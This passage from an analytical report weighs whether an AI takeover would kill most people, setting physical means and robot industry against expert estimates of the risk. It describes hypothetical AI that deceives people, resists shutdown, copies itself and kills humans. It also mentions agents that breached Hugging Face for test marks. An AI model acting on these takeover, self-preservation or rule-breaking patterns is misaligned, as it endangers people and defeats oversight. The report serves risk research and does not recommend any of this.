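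A claim that AI could kill people by means nobody can describe is impossible to refute. Xing calls this kind of appeal to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving". He says it may be good enough for a conversation, but laws need a chain of physical evidence. A professor writing in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* calls it a catch-22, because only a superintelligence could say what a superintelligence would do.

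Soares's point is sound as a reply to RAND, however, because a survey of three means cannot show that there is no fourth. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, makes the same objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, and history supports it. In 1925 a careful list of the weapons that could destroy a city would have left out the atomic bomb. By the 1980s, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the destructive power of the world's explosives had grown ten-thousandfold. A newer possible means is "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In 2024 leading biologists called for a halt to work towards them because the bacteria might cause lethal infections on an unprecedented scale. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think that technologies nobody has developed yet may well be the greatest direct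 risk of extinction.

So there are good reasons not to put the chance of an unlisted means at zero. Soares needs a much stronger argument, because he considers the death of everyone the most likely outcome. People can sometimes predict a result without knowing how it will happen, as a beginner can be sure of losing to a strong chess program. But that confidence comes from millions of earlier games, all of which started with equal pieces. Nobody has a record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, and people would start with the factories, the power stations and the armies.

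Intelligence also can't remove physical limits. Russell suggested to AFP that a future AI might take the oxygen out of the atmosphere, which holds roughly a million billion tonnes of it. Locking up even half of that as rust would take hundreds of thousands of years of iron production at today's rate. An AI might know a cleverer method, but any method would have to move or transform an immense amount of matter, so the size of the AI's industry would matter at least as much as its intelligence.

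The Existential Risk Observatory also makes an argument that does not depend on unknown technology. It points out that conquerors seldom kill everyone, because a show of strength is enough. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control this way could then kill people by ordinary methods over centuries. This answers RAND's point about isolated communities, since a ruler with unlimited time can find them. But the Netherlands was one small country facing a much stronger army, and an AI would have to subdue nearly every government on Earth. On this argument, the physical means are the easy part, and the risk depends entirely on whether AI could take control and would then choose to kill.

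Some risk specialists think the means matter little for prevention. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a fictional scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone with bioweapons and drones. It accepts that the details may look unrealistic, but points out that people would try to prevent the disaster much earlier, by not building a superintelligence or by making sure it shares human aims. This reasoning holds if people already agree that the risk is serious. But to decide how much progress to give up for safety, they need to estimate how likely the disaster is, and that estimate depends on the means.

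### Machines that could do without people

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping and not noticing, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer still considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

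If a pandemic killed most of the people who maintain today's power stations and computers, RAND expects the infrastructure AI runs on would almost certainly shut down before the AI could hunt for survivors. *Why They Disagree* records a version of this argument in which superintelligence arrives before machines can sustain themselves, so a collapse of civilisation would end the AI and leave some people alive. This is a strong argument against extinction but again a weak one against the death of most people, because an AI that misjudged the consequences or did not care about surviving could destroy itself along with its victims.

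Robots that could mine, build, generate power and make more robots would remove this dependence. Soares calls such an industry "a new mechanical life form". He says that once it existed, the AI might be able to turn off people who tried to turn it off. RAND's three scenarios all need someone who is trying to kill, but an expanding industry could kill as a side effect. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, machines cover farmland with solar panels because that pays better than growing food, and most people starve. An industry that spread everywhere would also reach isolated communities, even if nobody set out to find them.

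*Why They Disagree* also argues that the Earth lacks the energy and materials for such runaway growth. Those limits are real, but people would be in danger long before machines reached them. By RAND's own calculation, a quantity of certain gases smaller than the plastic the world produces in a year would be enough to make the Earth uninhabitable.

The better objection is that this industry doesn't exist and would take time to build. CNN notes that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling the Optimus robot, and no robots yet build one another from raw materials. If 100,000 capable robots existed today and their number doubled every year, there would be one for every ten people in about 13 years, too late for Hubinger's ten-year window. If their number doubled every four months, reaching that level would take a little over four years. Nobody knows how many robots an AI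 would need or how fast they could multiply. Chip factories and mines are also much harder to copy than robots.

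## Whether an AI in control would kill most people

An AI takeover would not necessarily kill anyone. People who expect mass death therefore also have to explain why an AI would kill people it had already defeated, or why it could not defeat them without killing them.

### Why an indifferent AI might kill

Nate Soares gives the standard reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). The essay concerns an AI that is wholly indifferent to people. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

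The simplest reason is that living things contain energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he had not checked for years, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight there. If that is right, the whole biosphere holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and the AI can burn it only once. But an indifferent AI would still take the energy if collecting it used less than it yielded. Even the small head start this gave could matter to an AI that planned to spread through space, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach.

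An AI could also kill people without having any use for their bodies. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. In a reply to the essay, Paul Christiano thinks it more plausible that very fast industrial growth would ruin the climate as a by-product.

Soares's other reason is that people are a threat. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be strong enough to challenge the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch everyone forever. One commenter disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little more energy than it takes to keep that person alive. Another suggested that the AI could destroy people's technology instead, but admitted that most people might die without it.

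An AI only slightly stronger than humanity would face the greatest threat, because it would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival systems. A far stronger AI would have less need to kill for its own safety, but its industry could do more damage.

### The cost of sparing people

Sparing people would use very little of a vast AI economy's resources. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, and the whole Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing everyone. Most of that gain would come from not having to slow its growth to keep the Earth habitable, a delay he estimates at closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100, and people spend far more than that protecting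 nature or honouring gods they doubt exist.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replies that being able to spare Earth's sunlight easily would not give a superintelligence a reason to do so. Earth's share of the Sun's light is about the same proportion as $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he is rich. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that most people could easily feed the nearest anthill but don't.

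This is a good answer if the AI is wholly indifferent to people, because it would then have no reason to give up even a tiny share of its resources for them. But even a weak reason to keep people alive could outweigh the loss of a billionth of its resources.

The billionth is a share of what an AI would own after spreading through space, and sparing people would take a larger share before then. While its industry is confined to Earth, the AI would compete for land with farms and pastures, which cover more than a third of the total. War between AIs could make sparing people harder still, and Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If all AIs slowed down by a few days to spare people, they would lose almost nothing, but one that slowed down alone might lose the war.

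### Would slight care be enough?

Christiano thinks there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. Training produces messy preferences, and people feature in nearly everything a language model learns from. He admits that an AI could also end up slightly preferring people dead.

Even an AI that cared slightly about people might not save them. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a commenter supposes that the AI must give up one galaxy out of billions to save the Earth. If the AI values that galaxy even slightly more than living people, it takes the galaxy, however many others it has. Similarly, a shopper who likes peaches much more than apples buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

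Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who wrote the notes, replies that he means a different kind of care, in which the AI would give up a small share of whatever it owns. People often care in this way. Even someone who usually just weighs costs and benefits probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. The commenter thinks such care is natural in people but unlikely in an AI trained by reinforcement learning. Nobody has tested this on an AI that had resources on that scale to give up.

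An AI might also care about something other than the people now alive. Soares expects a powerful AI to find things that satisfy a weak preference about humans better than actual humans do, much as a plush toy might satisfy somebody who wanted a pet. He also mentions horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after cars replaced them. People keep the remaining horses because they like having them. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about humans could prevent their extinction without saving most of them.

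### What people could offer

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if it gained something by doing so. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI must buy it or steal it. The AI buys the zinc if people can punish theft severely enough.

Thompson then takes away people's advantages one at a time. If people can't punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, each AI has to limit what it takes or lose its producers. If they can't leave either, a patient AI still gains more by taxing them than by ruining them. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, and the AI can either take everything once, after which they starve, or take 30 units every year. If the AI values each year's income at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, the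 yearly tax is worth 30 / (1 − *d*) in total, which is more than 100 whenever *d* is above 0.7.

An AI without that patience might take everything. People could respond by producing only what they need to live, leaving the AI nothing worth stealing. It would then have to pay in advance for anything more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish, can't escape and can't persuade to think ahead.

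These incentives work only if people produce something the AI couldn't get more easily without them. If its machines could produce 1,000 units a year on the same land, it would lose 900 units a year by leaving the people there, and the more it valued future output, the more reason it would have to remove them. Economists often point out that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky replies that this does not show that trade is more profitable than taking the other side's land. Trade could therefore protect people while an AI depended on human workers, but probably not after robots had replaced them.

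An AI might also avoid killing people to protect its reputation. Greenblatt notes that people who stage coups often avoid bloodshed, since killing provokes resistance and drives away allies. Critics in the same discussion reply that coup leaders want subjects to rule and foreigners to trade with, and an AI with enough robots would need neither. Its reputation among people would stop mattering once they could no longer help or hurt it, and it would then have reason for restraint only if it expected to deal with some other power.

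Several proposals depend on such a power. Aliens who value human life might pay the AI to preserve people. In "acausal trade", two parties that can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. For example, people who kept control of AI in another part of reality might reward AIs there on behalf of an AI that spared people here. The AI might also spare people in case it is in a simulation whose makers are testing how it treats the weak. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the simulation idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007.

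In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that the makers of a simulation have no particular reason to favour AIs that are kind to humans. Aliens, if there are any, might also be satisfied with stored copies of people's brains. Even an indifferent AI could in principle make these bargains, but there is no evidence that anyone exists to make them with.

### Greenblatt's estimates

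Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* quantifies these considerations. Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, rather than acquired it through deals they mostly honour. He then separates three causes of death.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
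| A wish to kill people or do something as bad to them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The struggle for power, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The figure for industrial growth combines several guesses. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive is not enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or competing with others. Together, these give about a 70% chance that people survive the growth of industry. He raises this to about 75% because the AI might care a lot about keeping people alive, or might not want rapid growth at all.

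Taking all three causes together, he estimates that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of living people "in expectation". These figures are consistent because the second is an average over all possible outcomes. In 25% of takeovers everyone dies, and in the other 75% an average of 35% of people die:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

The 51% is an average across possible outcomes, so Greenblatt isn't predicting that exactly half of humanity will die. The same average is compatible with different chances that most people die. If every takeover short of extinction killed exactly 35% of people, that chance would be 25%. If a third of those takeovers killed 95% of people and the rest killed 5%, the average would be the same, but the chance that most people die would be 50%.

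Greenblatt also defines death and extinction broadly, which raises his toll. He counts a forced change to someone's mind as death if it leaves a completely different person, and he counts any extinction within 300 years of the takeover. His figures therefore cover much more than Hubinger's, which use a ten-year window.

The estimates depend heavily on trade with distant beings. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that an AI would care enough by itself to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on people. He gave a 75% chance that such trade would provide the incentive, if the AI cared about it and nobody offered more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be 84%, almost the same as his original 85%. But for a reader who gives no weight to such trade, the chance is only 35%. By Greenblatt's reasoning, industry would then kill a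 large share of people in about two-thirds of takeovers.

Greenblatt calls the notes "low-effort", and in that later comment he raised his estimate of the chance that industry kills more than half of people to perhaps 35%. The notes give good reasons to doubt that everyone would certainly die, but their support for any particular probability is much weaker.

### Christiano's and Levin's figures

Christiano's 2023 guesses imply a 50% chance that most people would die if AI took over. He put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%. The 22% is made up of 15% for a takeover by AI that people build and 7% for a later takeover by AI that other AI has built.

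Greenblatt's figure is also 50%, but it is the average share of people who die. Christiano said the two quantities were fairly close for him. He warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next, so the agreement isn't strong evidence that 50% is right. He gave a further 9% chance that most people die for other reasons around the time powerful AI arrives, such as a more destructive war. By his figures, almost half the risk of mass death from powerful AI doesn't involve a takeover.

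John-Clark Levin responded to Greenblatt in 2026 with a higher estimate, that about 89% of people would die on average if AI took over. He expects either few deaths or nearly total ones, for four reasons:

- People would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil. They would either win in time or give the AI a reason to exterminate them.
- Armies, hospitals and power grids limit the damage until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly.
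- An AI would need a narrow range of abilities and aims to kill about half of humanity. Levin compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.
- A rogue AI might be irrational and kill people even at great cost to itself.

The first reason seriously weakens the idea that people would die passively while industry grew around them, though an AI that took power by stealth might leave them no chance to fight. The comparison with airliners is weaker, because passengers are all in the same crash while humanity is spread across the planet. Some researchers estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill about 60% of humanity. On irrationality, the agents that broke into Hugging Face looked more overzealous than deranged. But they attacked a company for test marks they could have got without doing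 so, which supports Levin's doubt that an AI would weigh costs sensibly.

Levin's 89% also depends on what he counts as a takeover. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny captive remnant, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If half of people die on average in the second case, the average death toll across the first two cases is (29 + 4) / 37, or 89%. So Levin seems to count none of the remaining 63% as takeovers. If ten of those percentage points were takeovers that killed almost nobody, the average would fall to 33 / 47, or 70%.

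### Does the death toll matter?

Greenblatt and Levin think people should act in much the same way whether an AI takeover would kill 25% of them on average or 90%. Christiano finds the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and also cares a great deal about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation. Soares cares mostly about what becomes of the universe over the very long run. If AI takes over, that future is probably lost whether or not people survive on Earth. On all these views, preventing a takeover is the priority, however many people it would kill.

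A reader who cares mainly about people now alive could reasonably disagree. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10%. If a takeover would kill 25% of people on average, each person's chance of dying in one is 2.5%. If it would kill 90%, the chance is 9%. The difference is more than 500 million expected deaths, which could change how much medical progress, for example, someone would give up for safety.

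The death toll also affects which precautions are worth taking. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts even if they did not ultimately prevent a takeover. Better pandemic defences might be one such measure. They would matter little to someone who cares only about who controls the distant future, but they could save a great many people alive today.

A commenter on Soares's essay also raised a concern about honesty. The commenter argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If death is not nearly certain, saying that it is would frighten people into supporting a cause they might otherwise rank lower. The commenter compared this with a climate activist falsely claiming that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares replied that he does expect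 death in nearly every case, and that on reflection people would find they care about more than pleasant lives for themselves and their families.

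## What probabilities experts give, and why they differ

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If progress is slow, so that AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work, the figures for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

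The institute did not ask how likely AI is to kill most people, and the panel's answers don't show how much less likely that is.

In the rapid future, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow future, AI's share is about 30%. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered non-AI dangers large risks in their own right. So the experts disagree partly about what counts as an AI catastrophe. For example, a nuclear war that began with an AI's false alarm could be classified either way.

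The panel gave no overall probability. Someone who thinks the rapid future has an 80% chance and the slow one 20%, ignoring everything in between, gets 8.4% by 2100, or 3.6% with the weights reversed. In an earlier round, panel members predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid description fitted best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the institute revised it after critics pointed out the difference.

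Some of the panel has also underestimated AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave AI a 30% chance or less of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI's system solved one of these seven famous mathematics problems in September 2026. That is a reason to give the rapid future more weight, although that future also requires AI to match people at physical work.

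The panel is much surer that AI will do serious harm than that the harm will reach this scale. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Some members expected such events to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Experts in other studies also give higher probabilities for lower thresholds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2026), the MIT panel's study, found that experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, with a million deaths enough to count as a catastrophe.

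### How the answer depends on who is asked

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed their invitees, leading figures in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

This is much higher than the panel's 10%, but the two figures measure different things. The summit question covered every cause and included disempowerment. One respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war, and another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. People who think the risk is tiny were also unlikely to be invited, because they seldom make a career of reducing it. One critic guessed that the guests represented only about 30% of thinking about these risks.

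Self-selected audiences can give even higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who came to a discussion at Harvard. Their median answer before it began was between 40% and 60%.

AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by writing to everyone it can find who has published at any of six leading venues for AI research. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* drew responses from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those it reached. Asked about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines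 left out disempowerment and made researchers seem to agree when their opinions ranged widely.

The next survey collected answers in December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. The median had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest change of opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. About half of the researchers gave at least 10%, and about a quarter at least 25%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023 between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The rise is therefore smaller than the doubled median suggests. The 2024 answers predate the Hugging Face breach and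 nearly all of the recent progress in mathematics.

Only 10% of those invited responded to the 2024 survey, and critics have suspected that worried researchers are more likely to take part. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation does not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. Researchers who said they had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. This makes it hard to attribute the figure to researchers already worried about AI, but it also raises doubts about how much expertise the figure reflects. The survey may also be biased in the other direction, because frontier AI companies now publish less at these venues and their staff are probably underrepresented.

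### The 2022 tournament

Researchers take about 15 minutes to fill in a survey. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute spent months on the same subject with 169 people, including 80 superforecasters, who have a track record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could revise their figures after reading each other's arguments.

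Forecasts for 2100 cannot be scored in time to reward the best forecasters, so the organisers also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and rewarded those who came closest. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that people who did well at this also gave lower risks. The median chance of extinction by 2100 was 3% among all the AI experts, but 0.24% among the five who best predicted others' answers. This would be a strong argument for the lower figure if people who are good at predicting others' opinions were also good at predicting the future, but nobody knows whether they are. Superforecasters also had an advantage at this task because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

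| Who answered | When | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | May–June 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of people within five years | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | – |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | Same | 1% | 5% | 10% | – |
| 59 summit guests | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | – | – | 25% | – |
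| AI Impacts: researchers | December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | – | – | – | 10% |
| AI Impacts: researchers | October 2023 | Same | – | – | – | 5% |
| Tournament: AI experts | June–October 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of people within five years | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | – |
| Tournament: superforecasters | June–October 2022 | Same | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | – |
| Tournament: AI experts | June–October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | – |
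| Tournament: superforecasters | June–October 2022 | Same | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | – |

All the figures are medians, and none is for the death of most people. The tournament comes closest because it asked about both a smaller and a larger disaster. Its AI experts thought AI was four times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to kill nearly everyone, and its superforecasters thought it was almost six times as likely. Their estimates for the death of most people within a five-year period would presumably have fallen between their estimates for those two disasters.

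The superforecasters also thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. This fits the evidence on physical means, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and nobody would be trying to hunt them down.

The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100, more than the 2026 panel gave even assuming rapid progress. The difference probably comes largely from who took part, since experts are unlikely to have become less worried while AI improved so quickly. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended meetings of effective altruism, a movement long concerned about AI risk.

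### What individuals say

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to today's AI, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable. That supports Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. But Hinton added that nobody knows how to estimate that probability, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

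*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two other estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, and in 2023 Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% chance of a catastrophic result. Neither estimate includes a death toll. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio, thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity.

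Some people who have worked at the leading companies give much higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Irving named no time limit. Klainerman also reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI estimates 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, a risk he considers absurdly high.

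Irving's and Nanda's figures come from interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that largely agrees with Jacob Coxon. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders are very worried, but they can't show how many are.

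The figure 10% recurs in these estimates partly because people have heard it before. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. The models learned from much the same writing, so their answers are far from independent. Researchers also influence one another's estimates, though to a lesser extent, because they read the same surveys and work together.

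### Building an estimate from parts

Another way to estimate the risk is to divide the disaster into steps. In the best-known attempt, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considered AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. He estimated the chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 from six premises, judging how likely each was if the earlier ones were true.

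| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
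| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The final 5% is the probability of disempowerment that ruins humanity's future, which need not involve most people dying. Estimating the probability that most people die would mean replacing the last premise with the chance that an AI in control would kill most people. If that chance is 50%, as Paul Christiano's guesses imply, the total falls to 2.7%.

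The method lets readers change a single premise and see how the total changes. Since Carlsmith wrote, AI has progressed much faster than most people expected. If the first premise is now certain and nothing else changes, the total rises to almost 8%. If the third premise also rises from 40% to 60%, the total is nearly 12%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

But any outcome looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. If both lists describe the same event, they should give the same answer, because each of the twelve smaller steps should be more likely. In practice, people hesitate to assign 95% or 99% to a claim about the future, so a longer list tends to lower the result. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster, such as war.

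Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from the opposite side in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They ask how humanity might survive and describe four ways:

- Scientific obstacles prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- People ban the research that would make it so powerful.
- AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- Its goals are dangerous, but people can reliably detect this and disable it.

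Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 90% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 66%. The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, but here people have to explain why things would go well, which makes some difficulties easier to see. For instance, oversight has to keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist, and a 1% chance of failure each year means a 63% chance of at least one failure over a century.

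This method tends to overestimate the risk instead. Any one way of surviving can look doubtful, and it is easy to leave some off the list, such as an AI losing a war against people that it started too early, or rival AIs holding one another back. Someone sceptical of every specific prediction might give each survival story a 20% chance, which implies a 41% chance of destruction. The same person might give each of Carlsmith's premises 50%, which implies less than 2%. The two calculations cover slightly different outcomes, but the difference is too small to explain the gap. Doing both can show people that their opinions are inconsistent.

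### Why two months of argument changed so little

Discussion should reduce the disagreement if it comes from not knowing the other side's arguments. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried participants were experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. They read background material, talked by video and tried to find out why they disagreed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

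At the start of the study, the worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. By the end these were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their minds. The study counted extinction and a collapse of civilisation as existential catastrophes, but not a loss of control that left people alive and prosperous. The organisers chose people who already disagreed strongly, so the gap is larger than it would be between two randomly chosen experts.

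As a check, the organisers also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100. That wording is unusually close to this report's question of whether most people could die. The median worried participant said 32% and the median sceptic said 1%.

The two groups agreed on more than these figures suggest. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields. They also gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. But the worried group expected that in 2045 AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics also thought that AI would seldom develop lethal goals, that killing everyone would remain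 hard, and that society would respond to the danger.

Participants looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to close, on average, only about 5% of the gap between the sceptics and the worried group, or roughly one percentage point out of more than 20. Sceptics mostly wanted to see demonstrations of dangerous behaviour or new lethal technologies, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research. Evidence that would persuade one group would often not persuade the other. The Hugging Face breach three years later killed nobody, but it was the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for.

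The two groups also started from different historical precedents. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group recalled that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. But the slow pace of past change is weak evidence about a technology that can speed up its own development. The extinctions are an imperfect comparison too, because people build AI and can test it first, which the mammals could not do with humans.

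The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. In a discussion of the study, one commenter thought this was natural, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade good forecasters is a strong sign that the one about AI is wrong too. That is a fair reason to lower an estimate, but it isn't enough to justify 0.12%, since most of the sceptics had earned their reputation on short-range questions about politics and economics.

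Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts offers another explanation. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

Field's result could mean that reading more about the risk would make experts worry more, or that people who already worry are more likely to read about it. The 2023 project supports the second explanation, because its sceptics could summarise the other side's arguments well and remained sceptical. Still, many of the experts in ordinary surveys have probably never considered the main argument for the risk, so their low figures are weak evidence against it. Field also found that 78% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned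 about catastrophic risks, so experts unfamiliar with the theory did not usually dismiss the problem.

### Are the numbers good enough to guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that putting a percentage on the risk of extinction by AI makes the estimate look more exact than it is. In a 2024 essay, they compare this risk with risks that people can calculate. Insurers know how often cars crash because there are millions of past crashes. Astronomers have few examples of large asteroid impacts, but they have a theory of how asteroids move. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates of its probability rest only on personal judgement.

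A good record on other questions does little to show whose forecast is right. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 100 unlikely, independent events and another gives 1% to each. The chance that none of them happens is 90% if the first forecaster is right and 37% if the second is. So if none happened, that would be only weak evidence for the lower figure, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of ten. The sceptics and the worried group in the 2023 project differed by a factor of more than 150, but they were forecasting a single event.

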